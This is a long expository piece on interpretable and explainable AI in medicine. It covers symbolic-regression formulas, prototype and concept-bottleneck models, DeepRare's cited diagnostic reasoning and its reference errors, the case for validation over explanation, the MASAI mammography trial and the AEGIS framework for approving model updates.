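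Unless constrained, such searches tend to produce very long formulas. A Dutch group develops GP-GOMEA, a form of genetic programming designed to find short ones. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (Virgolin, Alderliesten and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works.

Every formula has to fit into the same fixed tree. A tree with three levels has seven positions, with one at the top, two below it, and two more below each of those. To store (nodes + age) × size, the software puts "×" at the top, "+" and "size" on the second level, and "nodes" and "age" under the "+". The two positions under "size" are unused because "size" needs no inputs, but they are used if a later change replaces "size" with an operation. A fourth level brings the total to 15 positions.

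Because all the trees have the same shape, the software can compare a given position across the whole population and learn which positions belong together. It measures this by mutual information:

MI(i, j) = H(i) + H(j) − H(i, j)

H is the entropy, a measure of how varied the contents of a position are across the population, and H(i, j) is the entropy of two positions together. For example, if half the formulas have "+" in one position and half have "×", and another position is split evenly between "age" and "size", each position has an entropy of 1 bit. If "+" always occurs with "age" and "×" with "size", the pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the contents are unrelated, the pair has an entropy of 2 bits and the mutual information is 0. The software merges the most closely linked positions into sets, then merges those sets into larger ones.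 The method also corrects for links that come only from how it fills the first trees, such as those that arise because the bottom row can't hold operations.

The software then tries to improve each formula by going through the sets in random order. For each set, it picks another formula at random and copies the contents of the positions in that set from the other formula's tree. It keeps the change if the error on the training data gets no worse and otherwise undoes it. A tree with 15 positions has 28 sets, so each formula goes through up to 28 trials before the software relearns the links and starts another round. Ordinary genetic programming ignores these links when it swaps branches, so it can easily break up parts that are useful only in combination.

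Virgolin and colleagues compared formulas produced by GP-GOMEA with decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, on ten datasets, none of them medical. With formulas of up to 15 positions, each method was significantly better on five datasets. With up to 31 positions, the formulas were better on seven. The size limit reduces accuracy more on some problems than on others. Raising it from 15 to 31 positions cut the error in predicting aerofoil noise from 35.4 to 24.9, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 100. For red wine quality, the error fell only from 63.4 to 61.9.

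Developers can ask for a range of formulas, each the most accurate found for its size, and let clinicians choose among them. Harrison, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *A Better Multi-Objective GP-GOMEA*, found that on all five of their datasets, searching for accuracy alone and recording the best formula of each size along the way worked better than searching for accuracy and brevity together. The search starts with small formulas anyway, so trying to shrink them further is mostly wasted effort.

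Extensions of GP-GOMEA allow richer formulas without a bigger tree. In *Improving the efficiency of GP-GOMEA for higher-arity operators*, Schlender and Alderliesten (2024) added if-then-else statements, so that one formula can apply different calculations to two groups of patients. In *Thinking Outside the Template with Modular GP-GOMEA*, Harrison, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) let a formula use smaller formulas as building blocks, which a reader can study one by one.

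### Reading a formula for breast cancer

Schlender, Romme and colleagues (2025), in *PISA*, used GP-GOMEA to predict how long patients with breast cancer would survive once the cancer had spread to their lymph nodes. This is prognosis and not diagnosis, but the formulas show what there is to read. One of them is:

risk score = (ER ≤ age) + size² + nodes + menopause − 2 × hormone

The score starts with the number of lymph nodes that contain cancer. It goes up by 1 if the patient has been through menopause, by 0, 1 or 4 for a small, medium or large tumour, and by 1 if her oestrogen-receptor (ER) level is no higher than her age in years. It goes down by 2 if she has had hormone therapy. A 60-year-old woman past menopause with four affected nodes, a medium tumour, an ER level of 20 and no hormone therapy scores 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. A small decision tree then combines the score with the progesterone-receptor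 level to sort patients into six groups, each with its own survival curve.

A clinician who can see the formula can question it. Comparing a receptor level with an age makes no biological sense, since the two have different units. The comparison works as a cut-off that rises with age, which an oncologist may or may not find believable. The two points for hormone therapy resemble the asthma rule. They are based on treated patients doing better, which doesn't prove that the treatment was the reason.

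A short formula can still be hard to follow. Another of the PISA models uses this ratio, in which lower values mean higher risk:

(2 × nodes + age + hormone) / (2 × menopause + size + nodes)

For a 50-year-old woman before menopause with a small tumour and no hormone therapy, the ratio falls from 52 with one affected node to 7 with ten, which is reasonable. But a higher age also raises the ratio, as if getting older were protective. Schlender and colleagues suspect that the ratio interacts with the model's other formula, which already contains an age cut-off. Few clinicians would work that out from the ratio. Virgolin and colleagues had warned that size is only one of the things that make a formula understandable.

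The PISA researchers also found a fault by reading a model for patients whose cancer had spread to the spine. One term in the model depends on whether the cancer has also reached the brain or the internal organs. For patients with a moderate or unfavourable clinical profile, the term amounts to (brain − organs)², where each entry is 1 for yes and 0 for no. It equals 1 if the cancer has reached only one of the two, and 0 if it has reached neither or both. The model therefore gave the patients with the most widespread disease the same prognosis as those with the least. Only 3.4% of these patients in the development data had both kinds of spread, so the error barely affected the model's accuracy. The researchers point out that a clinician could choose another of the available formulas, or rule out this behaviour and run the search again.

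### Prototype networks for images

No short formula can diagnose a mammogram from its pixels. Rudin suggests starting from how experts explain images to one another. They point to part of the picture and say what it looks like.

A prototype network builds this into the calculation. It begins with the same convolutional layers as an ordinary image classifier, which turn each patch of the image into a list of numbers. During training, the network also picks out parts of training images that are typical of each class, and these are its prototypes. For a new image, it finds the patch closest to each prototype. In the version that Chen, Li and colleagues published in 2019, the similarity depends on the distance d between the two lists of numbers:

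similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The small constant ε only prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a close match with d² = 0.1 scores 2.4, and a poor one with d² = 4 scores 0.2. The network multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the results to get the score for a class. For a photograph of a sparrow, it can display the bird's head beside a stored head, its throat beside a stored throat, and the points each match contributed. Rudin does not count this as a post-hoc explanation because those points are the terms of the sum that determined the classification.

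Barnett, Rudin and colleagues at Duke adapted the design to mammography in 2021. Their model assesses a breast mass by its margin, or edge. A smooth, sharp margin usually indicates a harmless mass, while one with radiating spikes suggests cancer. The network scores the margin against prototypes of each type, then calculates the chance of cancer from those scores. Mammography datasets are small, and a network can easily pick up on irrelevant tissue. Radiologists therefore marked the important regions on some of the training images, and the training penalised prototypes that responded to anything else. The researchers found no loss of accuracy in classifying margins compared with an ordinary network trained on the same data.

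A radiologist can disagree with such a model in professional terms, by saying that a margin is not spiky. But she can read only the last steps of the calculation. The lists of numbers come from layers as opaque as CheXNet's, and two patches may have similar lists because of their brightness or grain rather than the spikes. Retrieval of similar cases has the same uncertainty, although here the comparison at least determines the output. Experiments, like one that researchers have run with sonographers, can test whether clinicians do better with such comparisons.

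### Concepts that a clinician can correct

A concept bottleneck model makes its predictions from named features, called concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 and tried it on X-rays of knees with osteoarthritis. One part of the model scores concepts such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. A second part calculates the severity of the disease from these scores alone. The design is called a bottleneck because all the information has to pass through the concepts.

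A made-up model for moles shows what this allows. It scores three concepts between 0 and 1 and combines them as follows:

log-odds of melanoma = −3 + 2 × irregular border + 1.5 × several colours + 1 × asymmetry

For one photograph the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. The log-odds are −3 + 1.8 + 0.3 + 0.5 = −0.4, which is a probability of 40%. The dermatologist sees that a hair lying across the mole made its border look irregular, so she changes the border score from 0.9 to 0. The log-odds fall to −2.2 and the probability to 10%. A heat map could have shown her that the model had responded to the border, but it would have given her no way to correct the error. In Koh and colleagues' tests, correcting a few concepts made the predictions for knees considerably more accurate.

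The design requires experts to label the concepts in the training images, which is slow. The list of concepts may also be incomplete. If a mole's texture helps to identify melanoma but isn't on the list, a strict bottleneck cannot use it.

A model can learn to get round this restriction during training, which defeats its purpose. Developers often train both parts together, so that the concept scores come close to the experts' labels and also lead to good diagnoses. A dermatologist would read scores of 0.90 and 0.93 alike as meaning that the border is irregular. But the concept part can learn to use the difference to pass on other information, such as texture or the presence of a ruler in the photograph, and the diagnostic part can learn to use that information. Mahinpei and colleagues drew attention to this problem, called concept leakage, in 2021, and found that it can occur even if developers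 train the concept part first and the diagnostic part afterwards.

Leakage makes the model look more accurate than its concepts warrant and makes corrections unreliable. When the dermatologist changes 0.93 to 1 to confirm that the border is irregular, she also erases any information carried by the last digit, and the diagnosis may change for no visible reason. One remedy is to train the second part on the experts' own yes-or-no labels, so that it never learns a hidden code. Another is to round the scores before passing them on. Either remedy can reduce accuracy if the concepts are incomplete, and the size of that loss indicates how much of the diagnosis the concepts can't account for.

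### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, though supporters of post-hoc explanation justify complex models by their accuracy. She writes that complex and simple models often don't differ significantly in performance when the entries in the records are already meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1%. The gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again, and the most accurate final models had few terms.

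Rudin also offers a theoretical reason. A finite dataset usually can't single out one best model, so many different models will come close to the best accuracy. She calls this collection the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. Rudin presents this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists or provide a way to find one, which may be difficult. But it does shift the burden of proof, because the failure of one simple model no longer shows that a complex one is necessary.

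Prescience's developers compared it with a logistic regression, which fits only straight-line effects. The comparison does not show how an additive model with curves and pairwise interactions would have done.

The PISA study made a closer comparison using the C-index, the chance that, of two patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one who dies sooner. The researchers built their breast-cancer models on 1,546 Dutch patients and tested them on 696 German ones. The models that combined their formulas by Cox regression, a standard method for survival data, performed on par with DeepSurv, a neural network. Some matched or beat CoxKAN, a newer network, but most did not. The model with the risk score above reached 0.671 and the one with the awkward ratio 0.688, so the harder formula ranked 17 more pairs correctly in every 1,000. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers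 chose which models to display by their results in the German patients. On SUPPORT, another standard set of hospital data, formulas limited to simple operations could not match the best existing models, and Schlender and colleagues say closing the gap would take more complex formulas.

Whether a readable form is accurate also depends on whether it suits the pattern in the data. Aldeia, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores*, show this with Brush, a symbolic regression method that can put if-then splits anywhere in a formula. They used the emergency records of 10,000 patients, with 77 entries each. One task was to work out the mean arterial pressure, which is one third of the systolic blood pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic. Another was to identify patients whom CART, a points system for the risk of cardiac arrest,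 rates as high-risk. Size is the number of elements in the model:

| Method | Blood pressure: variation explained (R²) | Size | High-risk patients: precision-recall score | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.84 | 3,500,000 | 1.00 | 8,390 |
| Decision tree | 0.81 | 11,662 | 0.99 | 38 |
| Logistic or linear regression | 1.00 | 303 | 0.75 | 303 |
| Brush | 1.00 | 13 | 0.99 | 74 |

A perfect result is 1 in both tasks, and guessing would score about 0.09 in the second. The decision tree, which many people consider the most readable kind of model, needed thousands of branches to imitate a sum of two terms and still did it badly. The regression, in turn, had difficulty reproducing CART's cut-offs. A developer who tried only one of these two models would have concluded from one of the tasks that readable models are inaccurate. However, people wrote both target rules, so a short formula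 was bound to exist. The experiment can't show that one exists for cardiac arrest itself. Even with these known rules, one of the Brush formulas included oxygen saturation, which CART does not use.

Images are the harder case for Rudin. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains there, and she reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the networks their developers built them from. The Duke result on margins agrees with this, but it concerns one feature of one kind of lesion. Restricting an image network can make it less accurate. The network that developers rebuilt for class activation mapping, for example, lost accuracy even though they changed only its final layers. The loss is likely to be greatest where specialists can't name what they see, because then there are no concepts to label and no obvious parts to compare.

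For patient records, a hospital has good reason to ask for the best readable model first and to accept a complex one only if it is clearly better on the same patients. Rudin has proposed requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. The same comparison is worth making for images, but nobody can assume the result in advance.

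## Explaining a diagnosis in words

Where no readable model is accurate enough, a hospital can still ask for reasons in words, which is how physicians explain diagnoses to one another. A clinician needs no training in gradients or Shapley values to compare a written explanation with what she knows and with the patient, or to look up any citation it includes. Unlike a heat map, a written explanation can also name the sign in a coloured region, point out that an expected symptom is missing or suggest the next test.

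Weidi Xie of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues in an interview with 江庆龄 (2026), *谢伟迪：在这样的时代从事科研工作非常幸运*, that a doctor looking something up with AI is much like one consulting a medical book, provided she checks the basis for the answer. Xie helped build DeepRare, which diagnoses rare diseases and cites sources for its suggestions.

MYCIN could only explain a diagnosis by putting its own rules into English. A language model can generate many medical reasons for a diagnosis, but they are not a translation of its computation. How much they reveal about how the model reached the diagnosis depends on how developers set up the system.

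### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a language model makes the diagnosis and writes out its steps. Each word it produces depends on the text before it, so steps written before the diagnosis can influence it, but they may not. For example, one phrase in the referral might determine a diagnosis of pneumonia before the model writes a general argument for it. Reasons written after the diagnosis can't have influenced it. The reader sees reasons that support the diagnosis, but has to trust that the same considerations produced it. Researchers have devised experiments to measure how often the stated considerations produced the diagnosis.

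A language model can also write reasons for another model's answer. Suppose the emergency department gives a language model the chest X-ray and CheXNet's score of 0.87, and asks it to explain the score. It may reply that the left lower lung is cloudy, which may well be true. But it has no access to CheXNet's 121 layers, and it could write the same sentence even if the score came from the metal token in the corner. This post-hoc explanation is less closely connected to the classifier than SHAP, which runs the classifier, or Grad-CAM, which uses its gradients. Developers can give the language model the Shapley values to put into sentences, but the sentences will be at best as faithful as the values.

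In the remaining arrangement, the system searches guidelines, papers and past cases, and cites what it finds alongside its statements. A reader can then check whether a claim about a disease has support outside the model. The citation doesn't show that the source affected the diagnosis, since the model might have given the same answer without it. Most of these sources also describe the disease rather than the patient, but the system in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* cites the patient's own reports and laboratory values. It also uses calculators with fixed rules to stage the cancer, so a reader can inspect that part of the answer as they would a scoring system.

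The evidence a model cites is closer to a justification of its diagnosis than to an account of how the model reached it. That may be enough for a clinician deciding whether to accept the diagnosis, but it gives little help to a developer checking whether the model relied on a shortcut, because a model that did could cite the same papers.

### DeepRare, from symptoms to citations

Rare diseases suit this approach because there are more than 7,000 of them, and no physician can know them all. Patients often wait over five years for a diagnosis. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepRare searches for a diagnosis. *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

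DeepRare is built around a language model, by default DeepSeek-V3, with a memory that stores what the system has found. Six other programs extract symptoms, standardise disease names, search the literature, search past cases, analyse symptoms and analyse genes. They draw on outside sources such as PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders.

The first step turns the doctor's notes into standard terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of more than 18,000 abnormalities. A language model picks out the findings, and a matching program replaces each with the closest standard term or drops it if nothing is close enough. When physicians checked this step on 366 records, they judged 13.1% of the results incorrect. In one, the language model had turned "autoinflammatory syndrome" into sepsis. Such an error can cause mistakes in every later step,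 but clinicians can correct the terms in the web version.

The system then looks for web pages and papers on these findings and searches 67,795 past cases for similar patients. Two older diagnostic programs and a language model working without sources each suggest five diseases. The central model uses all this material to draft a list of possible diseases.

If the patient has had genetic sequencing, a program called Exomiser ranks the gene variants by how harmful they look and how well the associated diseases fit the symptoms. DeepRare's central language model uses that ranking to revise its list of diagnoses and gives reasons, so it is partly explaining another model's answer. For a patient with poor vision, Exomiser ranked a blood disorder first. DeepRare correctly ranked optic atrophy first, citing a damaging variant in a gene known to cause it. It kept the blood disorder in fourth place,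 noting Exomiser's high ranking and the poor fit with the symptoms. These reasons show why the language model ranked the diseases differently, but not why Exomiser had ranked the blood disorder so highly.

In the next step, which the researchers call self-reflection, the system looks up each candidate disease, and the central model judges whether the diagnosis is correct for this patient. If it rejects every candidate, the system starts again with a wider search. Otherwise, it writes a ranked list of five diseases, with a few sentences and numbered references for each.

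One published case shows what a clinician can learn from those references. A newborn had high blood ammonia, a swollen brain and poor muscle tone, and later died. DeepRare's first choice was OTC deficiency, an inherited failure to dispose of ammonia. It cited an article on high ammonia in newborns, the language model's own earlier suggestion of OTC deficiency, and a past patient who had a different disease, propionic acidemia. A clinician reading these references can see that only the article is outside evidence, and that it doesn't single out OTC deficiency. The correct diagnosis was a closely related disorder, CPS1 deficiency, which was not among DeepRare's five suggestions. A urine test often distinguishes the two, but DeepRare had no result for it.

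The final text only partly records how the model produced its list of diseases. The model is told to write each disease name before the reasons for it, so although it can draw on its earlier drafts, the new reasons can't have affected the name they follow. The researchers also forbid it to list the self-reflection step as a type of source, even though that step can rule out a disease.

Removing parts of the system reveals more about what drives its answers. With GPT-4o as the central model, Zhao and colleagues tested 40 cases from published papers. The language model alone ranked the correct disease first in 2.5% of them, and adding the search for past cases raised this to 62.5%. On 88 cases from a German clinic, the model alone ranked the correct disease first in 47.7%, and adding the search did not change that figure. DeepRare can cite past cases in both collections, although searching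 for them improved its first choice only in the published cases.

The language models in DeepRare were not specially trained to decide when to search. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) describes Deep-DxSearch, which several of the same researchers worked on. They trained its model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to decide when to retrieve information and match past cases. A log of such searches reliably shows what the model retrieved, but not how much each item influenced the diagnosis.

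### What the accuracy figures measure

Zhao and colleagues report accuracy as recall at k:

Recall@k = (patients whose correct disease is among the first k suggestions) / (all patients)

GPT-4o judged whether one of the five suggestions matched the correct disease, and at which rank. From symptoms alone, DeepRare's Recall@1 was 57.18%, compared with 33.39% for the next best method, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before answering. Both figures are plain averages over seven datasets, so a set of 40 patients counts as much as one of 2,283. Counting every patient equally lowers DeepRare's figure to about 44% and Claude's to about 28%, and reduces the lead from 24 points to 15. DeepRare's results ranged from 29% on hospital records from Boston to 73% on a collection of reported cases. The competing language models all date from early 2025 or before.

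Genetic data made a large difference at the two Chinese hospitals that supplied it. The figures are Recall@1:

| Hospital | Patients | DeepRare, symptoms only | Exomiser, symptoms and genes | DeepRare, symptoms and genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, Shanghai | 168 | 39.9% | 55.9% | 69.1% |
| Hunan Children's | 162 | 33.3% | 58.0% | 63.6% |

DeepRare includes Exomiser, so comparing the last two columns shows what the rest of the system adds. In Hunan, the difference was about nine patients. Genetic testing had confirmed the diagnosis in all these cases, and patients without a genetic finding may be harder to diagnose. News reports such as City News Service's *Chinese Experts Develop World's First AI System With Traceable Reasoning* (2026) give 70.6% for DeepRare and 53.2% for Exomiser. These are older results from 109 cases in the first version of the preprint.

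The researchers also compared DeepRare with five physicians who each had at least ten years' experience with rare diseases. On 163 cases, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 64.4% and the physicians in 54.6%. The physicians could use search engines, but they had only the list of standard terms and could not examine the patient or ask questions. None of them saw DeepRare's reasons, so the comparison didn't test whether those reasons help.

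Xinhua Hospital has been running DeepRare as a research tool that checks records overnight. Xie told 江庆龄 that it refers three to five patients a day to their doctors for another look. He also told City News Service, for *AI Scientist Applies Technology to Life Sciences Problems, Like Rare Diseases* (2026), that it had screened about 1.5 million records and identified more than 3,000 suspected cases. He said it found about 40% more patients who warranted a closer look than manual screening did. These are the developers' own figures, which nobody has independently verified, and they don't show how many of the flagged patients had a rare disease.

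Larger tests are taking longer than the team expected. According to WAM's *Chinese research team develops AI-powered diagnostic system for rare diseases* (2026), the developers planned in February 2026 to validate DeepRare on 20,000 cases within six months. At the end of October, Xie said they were still analysing data from several Chinese centres for a validation programme of 10,000 patients. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) welcomes the evidence-linked approach but considers its clinical impact unproven. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* recommends that, for now, such systems find evidence and rank hypotheses but not diagnose on their own.

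### How experts checked the references

In the DeepRare study, ten specialists checked the references for 180 randomly chosen cases, with three specialists reviewing each case. They marked a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to DeepRare's final diagnosis. On average, 95.4% of references were accurate. The abstract reports this result as experts agreeing with 95.4% of the reasoning chains, but the specialists did not have to judge whether the argument was sound or whether the references had influenced the ranking. Under this definition, a good article about the wrong disease could count as accurate, although Zhao and colleagues mention that some references failed because the diagnosis was wrong. Others failed because the model had invented the web address.

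DeepRare tests each link before it shows the answer, to catch invented addresses. The test establishes only that a page exists, not that it supports the sentence. In one published failure, the reference list for a patient with bone and joint pain included a declaration on population policy and two papers on head and neck cancer. Their PubMed numbers were 12345678, 23456789 and 34567890, which the model had almost certainly made up. Those numbers belong to real but irrelevant papers, so the references would pass a link test. Version 2.0, released by the developers in July 2026, links its reasoning to particular passages and figures, according to Xie. That should help clinicians who check the references spot such mismatches more quickly.

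### A fluent reason for a wrong answer

An obvious objection to written explanations is that a language model can justify a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. The patient with bone and joint pain had osteoporosis, deformed vertebrae and a low level of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme involved in building bone. In someone with severe bone disease, that low level points to hypophosphatasia, the correct diagnosis. The patient also had antinuclear antibodies, which are common in autoimmune disease but not specific to it. DeepRare chose Sjögren syndrome, an autoimmune disease, citing the antibodies and the joint and muscle pain. Each statement in its explanation is reasonable, but the explanation left out the low enzyme level, and a reader can't discover that omission by checking the statements it contains.

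This kind of failure was common. Three specialists classified 200 cases in which all five of DeepRare's suggestions were wrong:

| Main fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Gave findings the wrong weight | 82 |
| Chose a disease that looks almost the same | 77 |
| Chose a different disease with a related cause | 31 |
| Stated something false | 5 |
| Misused a source | 5 |

Fact-checking is best at finding false statements and misused sources, but these were the main fault in only 10 of the 200 cases. Each case received only one label, so the counts in the last two rows are probably too low. Zhao and colleagues use the hypophosphatasia case as an example of wrong weighting, yet the references in that case were also worthless. In another case, DeepRare supported a diagnosis of CREST syndrome, a disease of the skin and blood vessels, with two signs that were not among the patient's findings. A clinician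 who compared the text with the record would have caught that.

Written explanations therefore protect best against errors the reader knows enough to notice. A bone specialist would probably ask about the enzyme if an explanation left it out. The developers also hope to help doctors who have little experience with rare diseases, and those doctors are more likely to accept an explanation without it. Experiments in radiology and dermatology have tested whether written explanations help or mislead clinicians.

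One safeguard is to go through the patient's findings and check how well the proposed diagnosis explains each one. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes such a system, which compares two candidate diseases and traces the evidence feature by feature. Someone has to choose the two diseases first, whereas DeepRare was tested on 3,134 diseases. Still, a feature-by-feature table with a row for alkaline phosphatase would have made the gap in the argument for Sjögren syndrome much easier to see.

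## The case for testing models instead of explaining them

Each sentence of DeepRare's explanation for choosing Sjögren syndrome was reasonable, but the diagnosis was wrong. Some researchers think hospitals should judge diagnostic tools by their results rather than by the explanations they give. The best-known case for this view is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. Supporters of explanation expect it to win clinicians' trust, make decisions transparent and reduce bias. Ghassemi and colleagues consider this a false hope for decisions about individual patients, at least with current methods, and recommend rigorous validation instead.

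### What a highlighted region leaves open

A heat map such as Grad-CAM's shows which part of an image raised the network's score, but not what the network found there. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanation in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but they accept this point about images. They write that if a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network recognised a kidney. A physician looking at the map has to guess, and she is likely to guess that the network saw what she saw.

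A map can vouch for a decision only if it tends to look different when the model is wrong. Suppose 80% of a model's alarms are correct, and the map covers a sensible region in 90% of the correct alarms and 85% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm with a sensible map is correct is:

(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.81

The map justifies raising her confidence from 80% to 81%, although it may in fact raise it much more.

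Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help describe a model's overall behaviour. If the maps highlight the corner of the film in thousands of cases, a developer has good reason to suspect a shortcut, even though no single map would prove it. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also from 2021, warns regulators that many AI devices on the US market use models nobody can interpret, so a rule requiring explanations would in practice require post-hoc ones.

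### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors have never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients benefit can justify such treatments, and London thinks it can justify using a diagnostic model too.

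He adds cases in which a convincing explanation did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers stopped another trial early, this one of beta-carotene in people at high risk of lung cancer, because more people developed the disease and died in the group taking it than in the control group. Doctors' judgement is often opaque as well, since they adjust treatment to a patient's age and other illnesses in ways they can't fully explain.

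London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because any loss of accuracy harms patients. He thinks the asthma finding shows that a model should be used only for tasks on which researchers have tested it, whereas Caruana concludes that people need models they can read. London proposes that regulators set these limits, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

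### How to test a diagnostic model

Testing starts with external validation, which should cover calibration and false alarms as well as accuracy. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model would have looked excellent without it. London recommends using several outside datasets and looking for conditions that make the model inaccurate.

Researchers then calculate the results for each patient group, because a good overall figure can hide poor performance in one group. If 100 of 1,000 pneumonia cases are in patients over 85, a model that catches 900 of the 1,000 could be catching 94% of the cases in younger patients and only half of those in the oldest. Such differences are hard to measure in small groups. If a group has ten cases and the model catches eight, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026)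 describes hospital software that keeps a model out of clinical use until it has a label stating its performance by subgroup, its known failures and the date of its last validation.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the hospital runs the model on current patients and records its outputs without showing them to clinicians. Researchers later compare the outputs with the diagnoses. This shows whether the model works with the data available at the moment of prediction, whereas tests on old records can easily include later data by mistake. For example, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a demonstration sepsis model from summaries of each patient's whole stay in intensive care. Those summaries can include hours after the sepsis began, and the researchers say that clinical use would require a defined time of prediction. A silent trial also measures accuracy before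 the model influences care. Once clinicians act on alarms, a patient treated in time may never develop the disease, which makes a correct alarm look false.

A randomized trial tests whether a diagnostic tool helps patients. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the tool, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The results also reflect how clinicians respond to the tool's output, including when they ignore it. In the Copenhagen trial of emergency calls, the model outperformed the dispatchers, but its alerts did not significantly improve their performance.

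The hospital has to keep monitoring the tool after release. Afdideh and colleagues point out that incident reporting can't reveal a gradual loss of accuracy, because a gradual decline doesn't count as an incident. The PACS-AI software lets the clinicians who read the scans rate each output. In the 13 weeks to 3 August 2026, 78.1% of the 638 ratings at one hospital were positive, but the ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports. A clinician's approval doesn't prove that the output was right, so a hospital also needs to compare outputs with later diagnoses.

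Regulators require some of this testing, but few tools go through every stage. According to *Medical AI could move from treatment to prevention* (2026), evaluators have judged most approved tools on technical accuracy rather than patients' outcomes, and have followed few of them prospectively after deployment.

### The MASAI mammography trial

Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) measured outcomes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) compares AI-supported screening with the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years.

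The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* reports that the software also marked suspicious findings on the scans. The marks showed radiologists where the software had found something, but not why it was suspicious.

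The final results appeared in January 2026. The interval cancer rates below come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), and the other figures come from Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
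| Share of cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a fixed margin, and it met that test. Headlines about 12% fewer interval cancers overstate the evidence. The rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers in groups of about 53,000 women, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13 between counts of that size. The reported falls in large tumours and in more aggressive subtypes are based on even fewer cases.

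The gain in detection is more certain, but its value is harder to judge. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 29% more. Yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not have come to light within two years. Some may have been dangerous tumours that doctors caught early, and others may never have harmed anyone. Telling them apart would require longer follow-up. AI clearly reduced radiologists' work, cutting their reading by 44%.

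MASAI supports the case for testing because a screening programme doesn't need to know how the network calculates its scores to learn from the trial that this procedure is safe. The marks are a form of explanation, though, and MASAI tested them together with the scores and the smaller number of readings, so it can't show whether the marks helped. A larger British trial, described in the University of Geneva's *Medical AI*, is testing several AI systems on the mammograms of nearly 700,000 patients and could show whether other products perform as well.

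### Deciding whether to accept an update

*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that MASAI used version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara. MASAI's results don't automatically apply to the next version. The Greek news site Newsbeast quotes Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm as saying that most AI devices are "locked" after approval and don't learn from new patients. Every improvement requires retraining and new validation.

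Abtahi's group developed AEGIS, a framework for deciding whether to accept a retrained model, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. Afdideh and colleagues describe the procedure in a preprint from March. Developers set aside a fixed group of patients as a benchmark for every version and never train on them. New patients arrive in batches. Each batch first serves to test the model and then joins the training data for the next version. The software compares the new version's results with limits that the developers set in advance, starting with the most serious. In the sepsis demonstration, which ran for 11 rounds numbered from 0, the decisions were:

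| Decision on the new version | Main conditions | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | It catches less than 65% of sepsis cases | 10 |
| Send for clinical review | It is close to a safety limit, or clearly worse than the first approved version | 7 |
| Approve with extra monitoring | 30% to 70% of the inputs have shifted, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability | 6 |
| Approve | None of the above | 0–5, 8 and 9 |

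A separate alarm goes off if the model already in use falls below a safety limit on new patients, does clearly worse on them than on the benchmark, or if more than 90% of its inputs have shifted. In round 8, the new version passed AEGIS's checks and the alarm went off for the old one, which is a reason to replace the old one quickly. In round 10, the new version caught only 42.8% of sepsis cases, and the alarm went off for the old one as well. A hospital would then have no acceptable model. AEGIS has no authority to approve or withdraw anything, so people would have to decide whether to switch the tool off.

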